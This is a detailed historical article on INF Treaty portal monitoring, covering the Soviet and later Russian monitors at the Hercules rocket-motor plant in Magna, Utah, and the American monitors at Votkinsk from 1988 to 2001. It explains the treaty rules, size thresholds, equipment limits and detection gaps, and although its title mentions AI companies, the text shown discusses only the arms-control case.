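# Soviet and Russian monitors at the Hercules rocket plant in Utah, and what they show about foreign monitors at AI companies

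## The INF Treaty and the choice of two missile plants

From July 1988 to May 2001, the Soviet Union and then Russia kept inspectors in Magna, Utah, a town about 15 miles west of Salt Lake City, to watch the exits of a rocket-motor plant owned by Hercules, a private American defence contractor. American inspectors meanwhile lived in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city of 100,000 people near the Urals, and watched the exits of a state missile plant. On 2 July 1988, Colonel Douglas Englund of the US Army led 24 Americans to Votkinsk and Colonel Anatoly Samarin brought 21 Soviet inspectors to Magna, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official US history. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter and check what came out, but could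 not go in.

Arms-control officials call this portal monitoring. The portal is the single exit that any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, or its longest stage, had to use. A stage is a separately fuelled section of a missile, and its length and diameter help to identify the missile. The state that sends the monitors is the inspecting party, and the state that hosts them is the inspected party. The United States and the Soviet Union were each both. Neither had agreed to round-the-clock inspection of an arms plant before. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another chapter of the same history, notes that nobody on either side, including plant managers, had any experience of it.

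### What the treaty banned

Both teams were there because of the INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Washington on 8 December 1987 and which took effect on 1 June 1988. It required the two countries to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The treaty had no end date, but it ended on 2 August 2019, and the National Security Archive (2019) marked the occasion that day by publishing records of the negotiations.

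The American side worried most about the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, enough to reach all of Western Europe from Soviet soil. The Soviet Union began deploying it in 1977. Two years later, according to the narrative that opens the U.S. State Department's *INF Treaty* (1987), NATO decided to station 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe and to offer talks at the same time. The treaty banned both the SS-20 and the Pershing II.

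Inspectors can watch a missile being burned or crushed, but a ban on making new ones is harder to check, because it never ends and a violation would take place indoors. Article VI forbade both sides to produce or flight-test intermediate-range or shorter-range missiles, or to produce any stage of one. In the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988), which put the treaty before the Senate, the administration argued that the test ban would reinforce the production ban, because American sensors would probably detect a test of any secretly built missile, and without realistic tests its owner could not be confident that it worked. That argument is stronger for a new design than for the SS-20, which had been in service for a decade and which workers at a Soviet factory already knew how to assemble.

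### The SS-20 and the SS-25

The factory, the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, had assembled the SS-20 and in 1988 was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose range put it outside the treaty. Like the SS-20, the SS-25, which the Russians call Topol, travels on a truck and launches from it. The two missiles had similar first stages, their canisters (the closed tubes in which they travel) were similar in size and weight, and similar railcars carried them out of the plant. American inspectors therefore had to make sure, as The Moscow Times (2012) put it, that the Soviets were not sneaking an SS-20 out inside a slightly larger SS-25.

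Reconnaissance satellites could not settle the matter, because they can photograph a railcar or a canister but not what is inside. The negotiators partly solved this problem for missile bases. For at most three years, the United States could name an SS-25 base up to six times a year. Within six hours of each request, the Soviet Union had to open the roofs of the missile garages there and move the missiles on their launchers into the open for satellites to see. Such a display would not have helped at Votkinsk, where missiles left the plant already sealed in their canisters and loaded on railcars.

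The wording of the production ban made the contents of the canister matter even more. Under the second paragraph of Article VI, a country could build a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one, if no other stage was similar. The White House told the Senate that this exception existed because of the SS-25. The SS-25's first stage could therefore lawfully look like the SS-20's, but its second stage could not. The two second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres (3.07 and 2.87 metres). The SS-25 also had a third stage, which the SS-20 lacked. Whether a shipment from Votkinsk was lawful thus depended on the number of stages inside the closed canister and the length of the second, and inspectors had to be at the gate to check.

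The demand for resident monitors came mainly from Washington. General Roland Lajoie said in *The INF Treaty*, a status report from the first year of inspections, that the American side had particularly insisted on them. Lajoie ran the American inspections and had not negotiated the treaty, but the official history is consistent with his account. The Soviet negotiators told the Americans that they meant to go on building missiles resembling the SS-20, and named Votkinsk as the place. They also proposed letting the Americans weigh, measure and image the railcars leaving the plant.

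Monitors at Votkinsk could close off the easiest way to cheat, which was to use the existing assembly line and railcars. But Lajoie acknowledged that hiding SS-20s in shipments from the one Soviet site with 30 resident Americans "may not be the most likely cheating scenario". The monitors could do nothing about a secret plant elsewhere, and neither could Lajoie's other inspectors, who had the right to visit only locations that the two sides had listed in the treaty's data. Finding such a plant was left to satellites and other intelligence.

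### Why a plant in Utah

The United States had no counterpart to Votkinsk because it was not assembling any permitted ground-launched missile with a stage like one of the Pershing II's. Hercules had made the rocket motors for both Pershing II stages at its Plant Number 1 in Magna, part of the larger Bacchus Works complex, which also produced other rocket motors. The Pershing II work began in 1982 and stopped in June 1987, six months before the treaty was signed and a year before it took effect.

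A rule that applied only to plants assembling look-alike missiles would therefore have sent American monitors to the Soviet Union but no Soviet monitors to the United States. Nearly every right and obligation in the treaty applied to both sides. Under this principle of reciprocity, each side's monitors receive the same rights and treatment as the other side's. So the negotiators needed an American plant for Soviet monitors, and the sixth paragraph of Article XI gave a rule for finding one.

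Under subparagraph (a), a country could monitor any plant where the other country carried out final assembly of a ground-launched ballistic missile with a stage outwardly similar to a stage of a banned solid-fuel missile. If the other country had no such plant, subparagraph (b) allowed monitoring at "an agreed former missile production facility" where that country had once produced banned ballistic missiles. The treaty then named the plants, Votkinsk under (a) and Hercules Plant Number 1 under (b).

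If the Soviet Union had moved SS-25 assembly to a second city, the United States could have claimed a right to monitor the new plant as well, because branch (a) covered any plant that did the work. Branch (b) let the Soviet Union monitor only one plant, and the United States had to agree to the choice. But a plant could qualify under (b) because of what it had made in the past, even if it no longer did that work.

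Even so, the United States was giving up something it cared about by allowing portal monitoring at Hercules, the one American plant subject to it. The treaty barred all other on-site inspection of missile production plants, and the White House told the Senate that the United States had insisted on this for national security reasons.

The official history gives two accounts of who picked Hercules. In the chapter on the inspections, the United States "designated" it for the sake of reciprocity, but in the chapter on preparations, the Soviet Union "chose this plant". The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Geneva talks of 23 and 24 November 1987 nearly settles the question. Paul Nitze, a senior American arms-control adviser, told the two foreign ministers that the sides had agreed on portal monitoring but not on the American site. The Soviets wanted Hercules, while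 the Americans had picked a plant at Longhorn, Texas, from a Soviet list.

The Soviet delegation did not want Longhorn. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, described the open question as a Soviet right to monitor a plant that could produce Pershing II stages or boosters. After a short break, he said that if the United States could not accept Hercules, the Soviet Union would take a site in Orlando, Florida. The site was a plant of Martin Marietta, another defence contractor. Nitze said that all the machinery for Pershing II boosters was gone from the plant, but Colin Powell, the national security adviser, thought that the equipment might still be there. Akhromeyev suggested that in that case the Americans might prefer Hercules.

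On 25 November Reagan announced that the ministers had resolved the remaining obstacles (Reagan Library, 1987), and the treaty he signed two weeks later named Hercules. It is therefore more accurate to say that the Soviet Union chose the plant and the United States consented, after first proposing another. The United States "designated" Hercules only in the formal sense that the site needed American agreement.

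In the same talks, the Soviet delegation at first insisted on continuous monitoring at General Dynamics in San Diego, which would have put resident Soviet monitors at a second American contractor. The two sides had already agreed to check that the company was making no more launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles, but the Americans would accept only occasional inspections, and the Soviets gave way.

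### The twelve-month clause

Article XI also set a condition for ending the monitoring early. If, after the treaty's second year, neither country carried out final assembly of a look-alike missile for 12 consecutive months, both would lose the right to monitor the other's missile plants. The right would revive if such assembly began again. Although the condition applied to both countries, only the Soviet Union was assembling a missile of this kind, so both countries' rights depended on continued assembly of the SS-25 at Votkinsk. The official history paraphrases the clause as meaning that both sides would lose their rights if the Soviet Union stopped.

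Nothing Hercules did could trigger the clause. The company had already stopped making Pershing II motors, and another ten years without making one would not have shortened the monitoring. But if the Soviet Union had stopped assembling SS-25s for a year, its monitors would have lost their right to stay in Utah, even though Hercules would have been just as able to make Pershing II motors as before. This suggests that the Soviet Union had monitors in Magna mainly because the United States had monitors in Votkinsk, rather than because of what the Magna plant might produce.

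Akhromeyev did hold out for a plant that could make Pershing II boosters, which suggests that Moscow wanted real assurance and would not accept just any American factory as a token. But his demand concerned which plant the Soviets would monitor. Their right to monitor one at all came from reciprocity, and Lajoie, too, described Magna as the place where the Soviets exercised "their reciprocal right".

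The White House's analysis for the Senate misstates this rule. It says that if a party went 12 months without such assembly, that party's plants could no longer be monitored. Taken literally, this would have ended monitoring at Hercules by about the middle of 1991, since the United States never assembled a look-alike missile, but left the Americans in place at Votkinsk. Under the treaty text, which bound the two governments, monitoring would end only if "neither Party" did such assembly for 12 months, and the monitors in Utah stayed for another decade.

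### The bodies that ran the arrangement

To carry out its side of the treaty, the US Defense Department founded the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) on 15 January 1988, with Lajoie as its director. OSIA sent American inspectors to Soviet sites and supplied the escorts for Soviet inspectors at American ones. An escort is an official of the inspected party who accompanies the monitors and certifies their measurements. Lajoie liked having one agency do both jobs because reciprocity played such a large part. If OSIA restricted the Soviet team at Magna, the Soviets could restrict OSIA's team at Votkinsk in return. The official history records that reciprocity complicated portal monitoring more than any other type of INF inspection.

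Questions that the people on site could not resolve went to the Special Verification Commission, a US-Soviet body that met in Geneva. Either government could call a meeting to deal with a compliance question or to agree on measures to make the treaty work better. The commission could also adjust technical inspection procedures without sending the treaty back to the Senate. Only the two governments were members, so Hercules had no seat.

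## What monitors could do at a plant's exits

Article XI named the two plants and let monitoring begin 30 days after the treaty took effect, but it included almost no rules for how the monitors should work. Those are in the fourteen paragraphs of Section IX of the treaty's Protocol on Inspection. On 21 December 1989, after almost eighteen months of monitoring, the two governments signed a much longer document, the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*. It changed several of the Protocol's rules and added detail to others, including a speed limit of ten kilometres an hour for departing trucks.

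### The fence and the gates

Thirty monitors could not watch every door of a large factory, so the Protocol limited its exits. The inspected party had to keep an agreed fence line around the plant and choose one portal, with at most one road and one railway line, no more than 50 metres apart. The plant could have at most two other exits, for smaller traffic. Hercules had a portal with one road, plus two other exits. Votkinsk had a portal with a road and a railway line, and no other exits. Aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency at the site, and only after the hosts had told the monitors.

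The monitors could stand at the exits and patrol the fence. Under the Memorandum of Agreement, they had to announce each patrol and could use it only to check that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it, not to study the plant.

Outside the fence, the inspecting party could have up to three buildings for its headquarters and data collection, with 150 square metres of floor space in total, and a storehouse of up to 500 square metres. It could put scales, cameras, vehicle sensors and measuring devices at any of the exits. At the portal only, it could also install instruments for measuring a stage inside a closed container and an imaging system for seeing into one. The hosts could not interfere with this equipment or keep the monitors away from it.

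All these checks applied to outgoing traffic. The monitors had no right to stop or search a vehicle on its way in.

### The size thresholds

Under the Protocol, the monitors at Hercules had to let a vehicle leave unopened and without further inspection if it was too small or too light to carry the first stage of a Pershing II. That stage was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, and it weighed 4.15 tonnes.

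At Votkinsk, the size of a whole missile determined which shipments the Americans could inspect. Under the treaty's counting rules, the longest stage of a Pershing II counted as a missile because the Pershing II travelled in separate stages. The SS-20 travelled assembled in its canister, so the canister or the assembled missile counted. The canister was 19.32 metres long, but an SS-20 without its front section was only about 14 metres long and could have left in a smaller box. In an agreed minute of May 1988, the Soviet side therefore promised that nothing between those two sizes would leave Votkinsk, and the American side said that it would not inspect anything smaller than the canister. The Americans could not check the Soviet promise without looking at the shipments they had just agreed to leave alone.

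The memorandum of December 1989 changed the size thresholds for inspection. At Votkinsk, the hosts had to open any railcar at least 14 metres long, and any truck with a cargo section at least that long, unless they had declared a missile inside, in which case other checks applied. At Hercules, the length threshold fell from 3.68 to 3.25 metres, while the diameter threshold stayed at 1.02 metres. The lower threshold brought more of the plant's trucks under inspection. It would also have covered a Pershing II first stage shortened by up to 43 centimetres, for instance by removing a part.

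The memorandum also ended weighing at both plants. Instead, the hosts would open every undeclared vehicle that was large enough. Either side could cancel this arrangement on six months' notice and resume weighing, if they had agreed on the scales.

### Three vehicles leaving Hercules

Suppose that three vehicles leave the Utah plant on the same morning. The first is a delivery van with a cargo space three metres long. It can use any exit, and nobody has to declare it. The monitors may look at and measure the van. Since a stage 3.68 metres long cannot fit inside, they have to let it go without opening the doors, and neither Hercules nor the US government has to prove anything. If they had found that the van was large enough, they could have sent it to the portal. The 1989 change makes no difference to this van, because three metres is also less than 3.25.

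The second vehicle is a truck carrying a six-tonne machine tool in a covered crate five metres long and a metre and a half wide. Before the truck reaches the portal, the American side has to tell the monitors that a large shipment is coming and that it contains no missile stage of Pershing II size or larger. The memorandum requires at least 30 minutes' notice. The monitors measure the truck, find that it could carry a Pershing II first stage, and look into the cargo area. The inspection would end there if they saw only small boxes, but they see a crate large enough to hold a stage.

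The Protocol then makes it "the responsibility of the inspected Party to demonstrate" that the crate does not hold a banned missile or its longest stage. The crate's size is enough to trigger this duty, so the monitors need no evidence of cheating. But Section IX does not give them a right to unpack the crate or specify the method of proof. The escorts might lift one side of the cover or open one end, and they would presumably choose whatever revealed least about the machine. For short-notice inspections of former missile sites, the Protocol does give examples of acceptable proof, including partly removing a cover, measuring the object and weighing it.

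The end of weighing would have mattered if the crate had held only packing foam. Under the original rule, a scale could have shown that the truck was too light to be carrying a 4.15-tonne stage, and the truck could have left unopened. From December 1989, the monitors could look inside even a truck that light.

The third truck carries a rocket motor five metres long and a metre and a half in diameter, which the American side declares as a large missile stage. The declaration had to state only that the shipment contained a stage at least as large and as heavy as the Pershing II's first stage, without naming the rocket or the customer. The Protocol allowed the monitors to check this by using their own equipment to weigh and measure the shipping container and to image its contents. The equipment had to stay outside the container, and an escort watched and certified each measurement. The monitors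 could not do anything that might damage the motor.

Eight times a year, the monitors could also ask to look inside a container with a declared missile or stage. The hosts then opened the front end of the canister or the cover of the shipping container, and the monitors measured the length and diameter of the stage without taking it out. The memorandum required them to measure each dimension at least twice and to average two readings within one percent of each other. For a Pershing II first stage, one percent of the length is just under four centimetres. The motor on the third truck is far too big to be a Pershing II first stage, so the truck may leave.

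Under the memorandum, the Soviet side would not install an imaging system in Utah, and in exchange its monitors could see and measure every declared stage at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, so the limit of eight viewings a year no longer mattered there. Hercules probably gained from the exchange, because a tape measure gives only a motor's outer dimensions, while an X-ray can show how the motor is built. The Soviet side could still return to imaging if it gave at least nine months' notice and the two sides agreed on how to use the equipment. At Votkinsk the Americans kept their right to image, and CargoScan, their X-ray system, was nearly ready when the two sides signed the memorandum.

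If the motor had measured 3.68 by 1.02 metres, the monitors would have asked the escorts for an explanation. If the answer had not satisfied them, they could have asked for photographs and recorded the dispute in their report, and their government could have taken it to the Special Verification Commission. The monitors controlled the traffic light at the portal, which stayed red until they had finished, but the Protocol gave them no power to confiscate a shipment.

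The special vehicles that Hercules used to move explosives, including nitroglycerin, did not have to stop at the exits, because holding them at a gate while inspectors worked around them would have been dangerous. The memorandum let the Soviet monitors measure each type of vehicle once. After that, the escorts announced each vehicle at least half an hour ahead, the monitors identified it by sight, and it drove through. A cheater could in theory have smuggled out a first stage in one of these vehicles, but only if that type was large enough to hold one, which the measurement would have shown.

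### Rules for the monitors themselves

Each side submitted a list of up to 200 of its own citizens as proposed portal monitors, and the other side had 20 days to reject anyone it found unacceptable. It did not have to give a reason. The host could also remove a monitor later if it alone determined that the person had broken the inspection rules or had ever committed a crime on its territory. The inspecting party then had to take the person out of the country immediately.

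Removal was the main sanction, because the host could not arrest a monitor. Monitors had the same personal inviolability and immunity from local courts as diplomats, and only their own government could waive the immunity. The police could not enter their homes and offices or read their papers. Monitors still had to obey local law, and they could not do business on the side. If the host suspected that someone was abusing these privileges, the two governments were to consult under the treaty.

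On site, the escorts largely decided where the monitors could go. The Protocol required the escorts who accompanied them to include representatives of the plant. Off duty, monitors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant, which in Utah included Salt Lake City, but only for leisure and with an escort's permission. The memorandum also allowed the team leader or a deputy to visit the embassy with a colleague at most once a week. On these trips the hosts could search the travellers' luggage but not their papers.

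The equipment rules were meant to prevent monitors from bringing in a traffic sensor that was also a spying device. Escorts examined everything at the point of entry and could keep out anything capable of "functions unconnected with the inspection requirements of the Treaty". The memorandum required an inventory of any equipment the monitors meant to install, at least ten days before delivery. Escorts checked each item against an annex, which listed most items by model number. The Soviet list for Magna ranges from a tape measure to infrared vehicle detectors with transmitted pulses of no more than 0.1 watt. The monitors had to hand over installation drawings and operating manuals, and their patrol radios could work on only one agreed frequency.

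If the two sides disagreed about a piece of portable equipment at the point of entry, it did not go to the plant, and both team leaders sent their written views to their superiors. In practice, the host could veto equipment on the spot, and an inspecting party that wanted to use a new instrument had to persuade the other government first. Even equipment already in use had to leave the country if the two sides established that it could do something unrelated to inspection.

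The secrecy rule barred monitors from disclosing what they learned "except with the express permission of the inspecting Party", even after they left the job. For Soviet monitors, the inspecting party was their own government. The rule kept them from telling a newspaper or a rival company about a motor at Hercules, but they could report everything to Moscow. Moscow could then use or release the information without the agreement of Hercules or the US government. The company's main protection was the limit on what monitors could see.

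Within three days of the end of each month, the team leader gave the escorts a written report in English and Russian. It listed the number of vehicles with declared missiles or large stages that had left through the portal, and included any measurements and photographs. Escorts took the photographs at the monitors' request with the inspecting party's instant camera, and each side kept a print. The host could add written comments, and then the team leader and an escort signed the report. Because an inspector and an escort had also signed each measurement when it was taken, neither government could easily dispute the figures later, though they could still disagree about what the figures meant.

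### What the monitors could not detect

Even a perfectly run portal could show only that nothing large enough to count had left the plant undetected. If Hercules had made a new Pershing II motor and stored it on site, the United States would have broken both the production ban in Article VI and a rule in Article VIII that barred banned missiles and their stages from the production plants listed in the treaty's data. The monitors would not have learned of either breach. The monitoring still had some value, because the motor could not leave to become part of a usable missile while the monitors stayed. But the production ban had no end date, and the inspections would end at midnight on 31 May 2001, according to a December 2000 joint statement released by the State Department's International Information Programs office. A patient government could have stockpiled motors inside the plant until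 the inspections ended.

The thresholds left another gap because many banned items fell below them. The table compares some of these items with the limits that applied from December 1989, using lengths from the treaty's data and the agreed minute. The SS-12 and SS-23 were shorter-range Soviet missiles that the treaty also banned, and the data list Votkinsk as a production plant for both.

| Item | Length (metres) | Plant | Length limit (metres) | Large enough to count? |
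|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II first stage | 3.68 | Hercules | 3.25 | Yes |
| Pershing II second stage | 2.47 | Hercules | 3.25 | No |
| SS-20 without its front section | 14.00 | Votkinsk | 14.00 | Yes |
| SS-20 first stage on its own | 8.58 | Votkinsk | 14.00 | No |
| Complete SS-12 | 12.38 | Votkinsk | 14.00 | No |
| Complete SS-23 | 7.52 | Votkinsk | 14.00 | No |

The length limit at Votkinsk applied to the railcar or the truck's cargo section, so monitors could look into a long railcar even if its load was short. They had to stop once they could see that nothing inside was large enough to be or hold an SS-20. A truck whose cargo section was under the limit could leave unopened. The special vehicles that carried the SS-12 and SS-23 were 13.15 and 11.80 metres long, so either could have carried a complete banned missile out of Votkinsk without exceeding the limit.

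The gap is less serious than it looks for the Pershing II, which needed both stages to reach intermediate range. Monitors who stopped every first stage would have stopped the whole missile, unless the first stages came from somewhere else. The gap at Votkinsk is harder to explain, but it probably exists because the Americans designed the arrangement around one problem, telling an SS-20 from an SS-25. That problem did not arise with the SS-12 and SS-23, because the Soviet Union was not allowed to keep a look-alike of either. An American who saw one in Soviet hands after the elimination deadline would have known it was illegal, unless it was one of the few disabled missiles that the treaty let each side display.

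Portal monitors also could not stop the knowledge and equipment for making missiles from leaving a plant. A worker could have carried the drawings for a Pershing II motor out of Hercules in a briefcase. The moulds and tools for making the motor could have left by truck, because the monitors checked large crates only for missiles and stages. Another factory could then have made the motors out of the monitors' sight.

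### The measures meant to cover the gaps

The treaty relied on data and short-notice inspections to address stocks hidden elsewhere. Each side declared the number and location of all its banned missiles as of 1 November 1987 and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors checked the declared numbers in the first months and watched the missiles being destroyed. The agreed minute of May 1988 dealt separately with Pershing second stages, which were too small for the portal rules. The United States had to list the total number of these stages, show Soviet inspectors where they were at most of the sites the inspectors visited, and let the inspectors observe the elimination of every stage.

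After that, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The inspecting party gave at least 16 hours' notice before its team arrived in the country, but did not have to name the site until the team had landed. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team to the site. At current missile sites, these inspectors could look into any space large enough for a Pershing II second stage or the single stage of an SS-23, so they could find things that the portal monitors had to let pass. But they had no right to enter current or former missile production plants, where a violation was easiest.

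The main safeguard against a missile that had left a secret plant was that it could not lawfully be kept anywhere. During the elimination period, Article VIII confined banned missiles to listed sites, or to journeys of at most 25 days between them. After that period, neither side could possess any except disabled ones on display. A satellite photograph of an SS-20 at an unlisted base would therefore have been evidence of a violation, without any need to count missiles. Article XII barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and from concealment that impeded verification. The ban on flight tests added another chance of detection, though a weak one for a missile as familiar as the SS-20.

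These measures worked best against a force that someone was trying to deploy, because crews, launchers and bases are hard to hide for long. They were much weaker against a few missiles in an undeclared warehouse. They offered very little against a motor that stayed under a roof at Hercules or Votkinsk, since inspectors could not go in, satellites could not see through the roof, and the portal monitors would have had nothing to measure until someone tried to ship it.

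## Soviet and Russian monitors at the Hercules plant, 1988 to 2001

### Fencing off part of a working plant

The treaty gave Soviet monitors no right to watch the rest of the Bacchus Works, so the Americans had to separate the Pershing area from it, as Lajoie explained. They built a double fence, which was two miles long and nine feet high and enclosed 185 acres, according to Joseph Harahan's official history for OSIA, republished by the Federation of American Scientists. Lieutenant Commander James Szatkowski of the US Navy, who led OSIA's detachment at Magna, arranged the work with Hercules. The United States also built a new road for the portal.

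Soviet officials visited the site well before the monitors arrived. According to the Federation of American Scientists' chapter on the preparations, Vladimir Sadovnikov, the general director of the Votkinsk works, flew to Utah with two colleagues in February 1988 to discuss the preparations and the monitors' access to medical care. He had good reason to keep his requests moderate, since the Americans could ask for the same things at his own plant. A second delegation came in April. The Soviet side also received diagrams of the fence and the portal road, and photographs of the types of vehicles that would leave the plant.

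A week before the monitors were due, Lajoie flew in for a final review. He thanked Hercules for its cooperation after a difficult start, and told the local press that American escorts would always accompany the Soviets "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

### The first team

The first Soviet team flew to Travis Air Force Base in California on an Aeroflot jet, spent the night there, and went on to Salt Lake City in an American military cargo plane on 2 July 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the team's leader, Colonel Samarin, described the welcome to the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiya* as a "great ceremony" and a "very major event in Utah's life". The Deseret News, a Salt Lake City paper, described a smaller occasion, attended by officials, a handful of adults, and 13 schoolchildren from Magna who held a banner reading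 "Utah Welcomes Soviets".

The children had folded 1,000 paper cranes for the visitors as a symbol of peace. Robyn Levesque, who headed the parents' association at a Magna elementary school, hoped the inspectors might visit classes, because "we want the children to understand that Russians are people too". Time had earlier described the town as "unfazed" by the prospect of Soviet neighbours.

The monitors could have started work at once, but Samarin told the senior American escort, Colonel George Connell, that his team would wait until 5 July out of respect for the Independence Day holiday. The Americans at Votkinsk had begun checking vehicles on their first day. The Soviet side lost little by waiting, because Hercules had stopped making Pershing II motors more than a year before and could have removed anything it wanted to hide long ago.

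At a news briefing, Samarin said his team's task was to verify that "output banned by the treaty is not shipped from the plant". He expected his group to stay for two or three months before another replaced it.

### Watching the traffic

Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed in and out of the fenced area in an average week. That comes to about 60 or 70 departures a day, most of them presumably during working hours. The monitors watched or inspected every vehicle that left, whether it used the portal or one of the two smaller exits.

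Samarin told a *New York Times* reporter that his inspectors worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If all 22 took turns, five to seven would have been on duty at any time. That would have been enough to cover three exits and still send someone to walk the two miles of fence, which the monitors did at random times.

At first the Soviet monitors relied on their eyes, a measuring tape and a fixed measuring rod. When the American side declared a large load, the vehicle took the portal road to the Soviet inspection area, where the monitors measured the cargo. Before examining a rocket motor, they put on anti-static suits, because a spark can ignite the propellant. They could bring a vehicle into a shelter beside the road for the examination. An American linguist helped with questions.

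The Soviet equipment began to arrive in late July 1988, when a cargo plane brought four prefabricated modules and two small booths for the road exits. American officials inspected everything at the airport before it went to Magna. The modules became the data collection centre, the Soviet headquarters at the portal. Crews set them on concrete foundations in early October, and by mid-October the monitors were watching the portal from inside them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. During the first year, the two sides also installed traffic lights, gate switches and closed-circuit television.

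The Soviet monitors at Magna used simple equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) reported that they had four television cameras, while the Americans at Votkinsk had 28. The Americans measured vehicles with an infrared scanner connected to a computer, while the Soviets held up a long pole with black and white stripes. The pole was good enough for checking whether a truck could hold a Pershing II first stage. It also needed no export papers or spare parts and could not record anything that Hercules wanted to keep secret.

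### Why the Soviets did not use X-rays

The official history gives no Soviet explanation for the decision not to install an imaging system at Magna. American officials told the Los Angeles Times in 1989 that they doubted the Soviets would ever bring an X-ray machine to Utah, and there is no public record that the Soviets did.

The most likely reason is that they did not need one. Votkinsk shipped assembled missiles in closed canisters, but Hercules shipped only rocket motors, and a monitor who could see a motor could measure it with a tape. From December 1989, the Soviets had a right to see every large motor that the Americans declared.

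An X-ray machine would also have been expensive and slow to set up. The American one cost between $6 million and $14 million and was many months late. The American task at Votkinsk seems to have been more than slightly more complicated than the Russian one in Utah, though "slightly" was The Moscow Times's judgment in 2012.

But Hercules could, in principle, have hidden a Pershing II first stage inside the empty casing of a larger motor, and a monitor with a tape measure would have recorded a permitted size. The Americans had a similar fear that an SS-20 might leave Votkinsk inside an SS-25. The Soviet side accepted this risk at Hercules for 13 years, which suggests that it did not seriously expect the United States to go back to making Pershing IIs in secret.

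### Living in West Jordan

The monitors lived outside Magna, the town whose name both governments used for the site. Their first homes were in the Sun Arbor Apartments on North Temple in Salt Lake City. The Soviet delegation had approved this housing before the monitors arrived.

OSIA and its Soviet counterpart had agreed that the hosts would provide permanent housing within a year and that the monitors' own government would pay for it. American officials offered two options, and the Soviets chose a five-acre site in West Jordan, a small town about eight miles southeast of the plant. The complex had apartments for 30 people, a clubhouse, a swimming pool, a spa, a jogging path and a tennis court. It cost $1.6 million, or about $53,000 for each monitor.

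Construction of the monitors' permanent quarters began in October 1988. The Americans briefed the Soviet team chief on it every week and occasionally took the monitors to see it. The team moved in on 18 April 1989, about two weeks after the Americans at Votkinsk moved into their own permanent quarters. The two projects kept almost the same pace, as one would expect when each government could point to the other's progress.

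The monitors in Utah lived in an ordinary suburb, out of sight of the plant gate, while the American monitors in Votkinsk lived next to the plant. The distance probably suited Hercules, since off-duty monitors had no reason to be near the plant. Living in a suburb also gave the monitors more contact with local people than they would have had in a compound at the fence.

OSIA's Magna office received many requests for talks, interviews, home visits and appearances at local events, and passed each one to the Soviet team chief. He decided which to accept, and OSIA staff drove the monitors to the event and stayed with them. In July and August 1988, the team spoke to service clubs, community groups and business organisations. Sports events were especially popular. A photograph in the Federation of American Scientists' collection shows monitors at the First Unitarian Church, where they discussed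 conditions in the Soviet Union and took questions from the audience.

The monitors could meet a West Jordan family in a church hall or at a ball game, but they were forbidden to visit private homes. The reason may be that escorts could watch a conversation much more easily in a public place than in a home, but the official history does not give a reason or make clear which government wanted the rule.

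Local interest lasted well beyond the first summer. The Utah State Historical Society's *The United States On-Site Inspection Agency Records, 1988-1992* (2000) lists twelve folders of papers, ten of them filled with correspondence about the monitors' social and civic activities. The files show that the escorts at Magna spent a good deal of their time on these activities, which the treaty hardly mentioned. They are a poor guide to opinion in Utah as a whole, because people who disliked having Soviet officers nearby did not write to invite them.

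### Short stays and familiar faces

The Soviet team at Magna changed leaders often. Between July 1988 and May 1991, nine men led it over 18 successive terms of roughly two months each, according to a list by the Federation of American Scientists. Samarin served four terms, and Vyacheslav Yevdokimov and Vyacheslav Lebedev served three each. Over the same period, the American detachment had two commanders, Szatkowski and then Colonel William McNally of the Air Force.

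A Soviet leader therefore often dealt with an American who had been there longer and knew how earlier questions had been settled. The same few men kept returning, which partly made up for this disadvantage. By 1994 monitors were rotating monthly, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), and in 2001 a monitor still stayed four weeks at a time. A monitor who had not been there before had little time to form personal ties or learn the plant's routines.

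The limits on travel loosened. The original 50-kilometre radius included none of Utah's national parks, which are all in the south of the state. When the monitors left in 2001, the Deseret News reported that the United States had eventually opened all the parks and the places in between to them. The monitors still had to travel with an American escort.

Amy Fielding, who spoke for the American detachment in 2001, said the relationship had become more cooperative over the years. The easing of the travel rules supports her account. But the monitors did not get more access to the plant as trust between the two sides grew.

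### A new country and a new owner

In August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and by the end of December the Soviet Union had dissolved. The monitoring at Magna went on as before, according to the closing chapter of the official history on the Federation of American Scientists' site. OSIA also later reported that the break-up had not affected monitoring at either plant.

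The Soviet Union had sent the monitors, so its end raised a legal question. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the treaty's bans continued to apply to all twelve states that the United States counted as successors, but only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took an active part in carrying out the treaty. Russia maintained the team in Utah. The other three took part in decisions about the rules and were among the signatories of the December 2000 agreement on how to end the monitoring.

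The plant also changed owners. Hercules still ran it in early 1995, when the Deseret News' *Russians to check out N sites including Utah* (1995) reported on coming inspections under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons. By 2001 the plant belonged to Alliant Techsystems, another defence company. The monitors stayed because their treaty gave them rights at the named plant, and the United States government owed them access whoever owned it.

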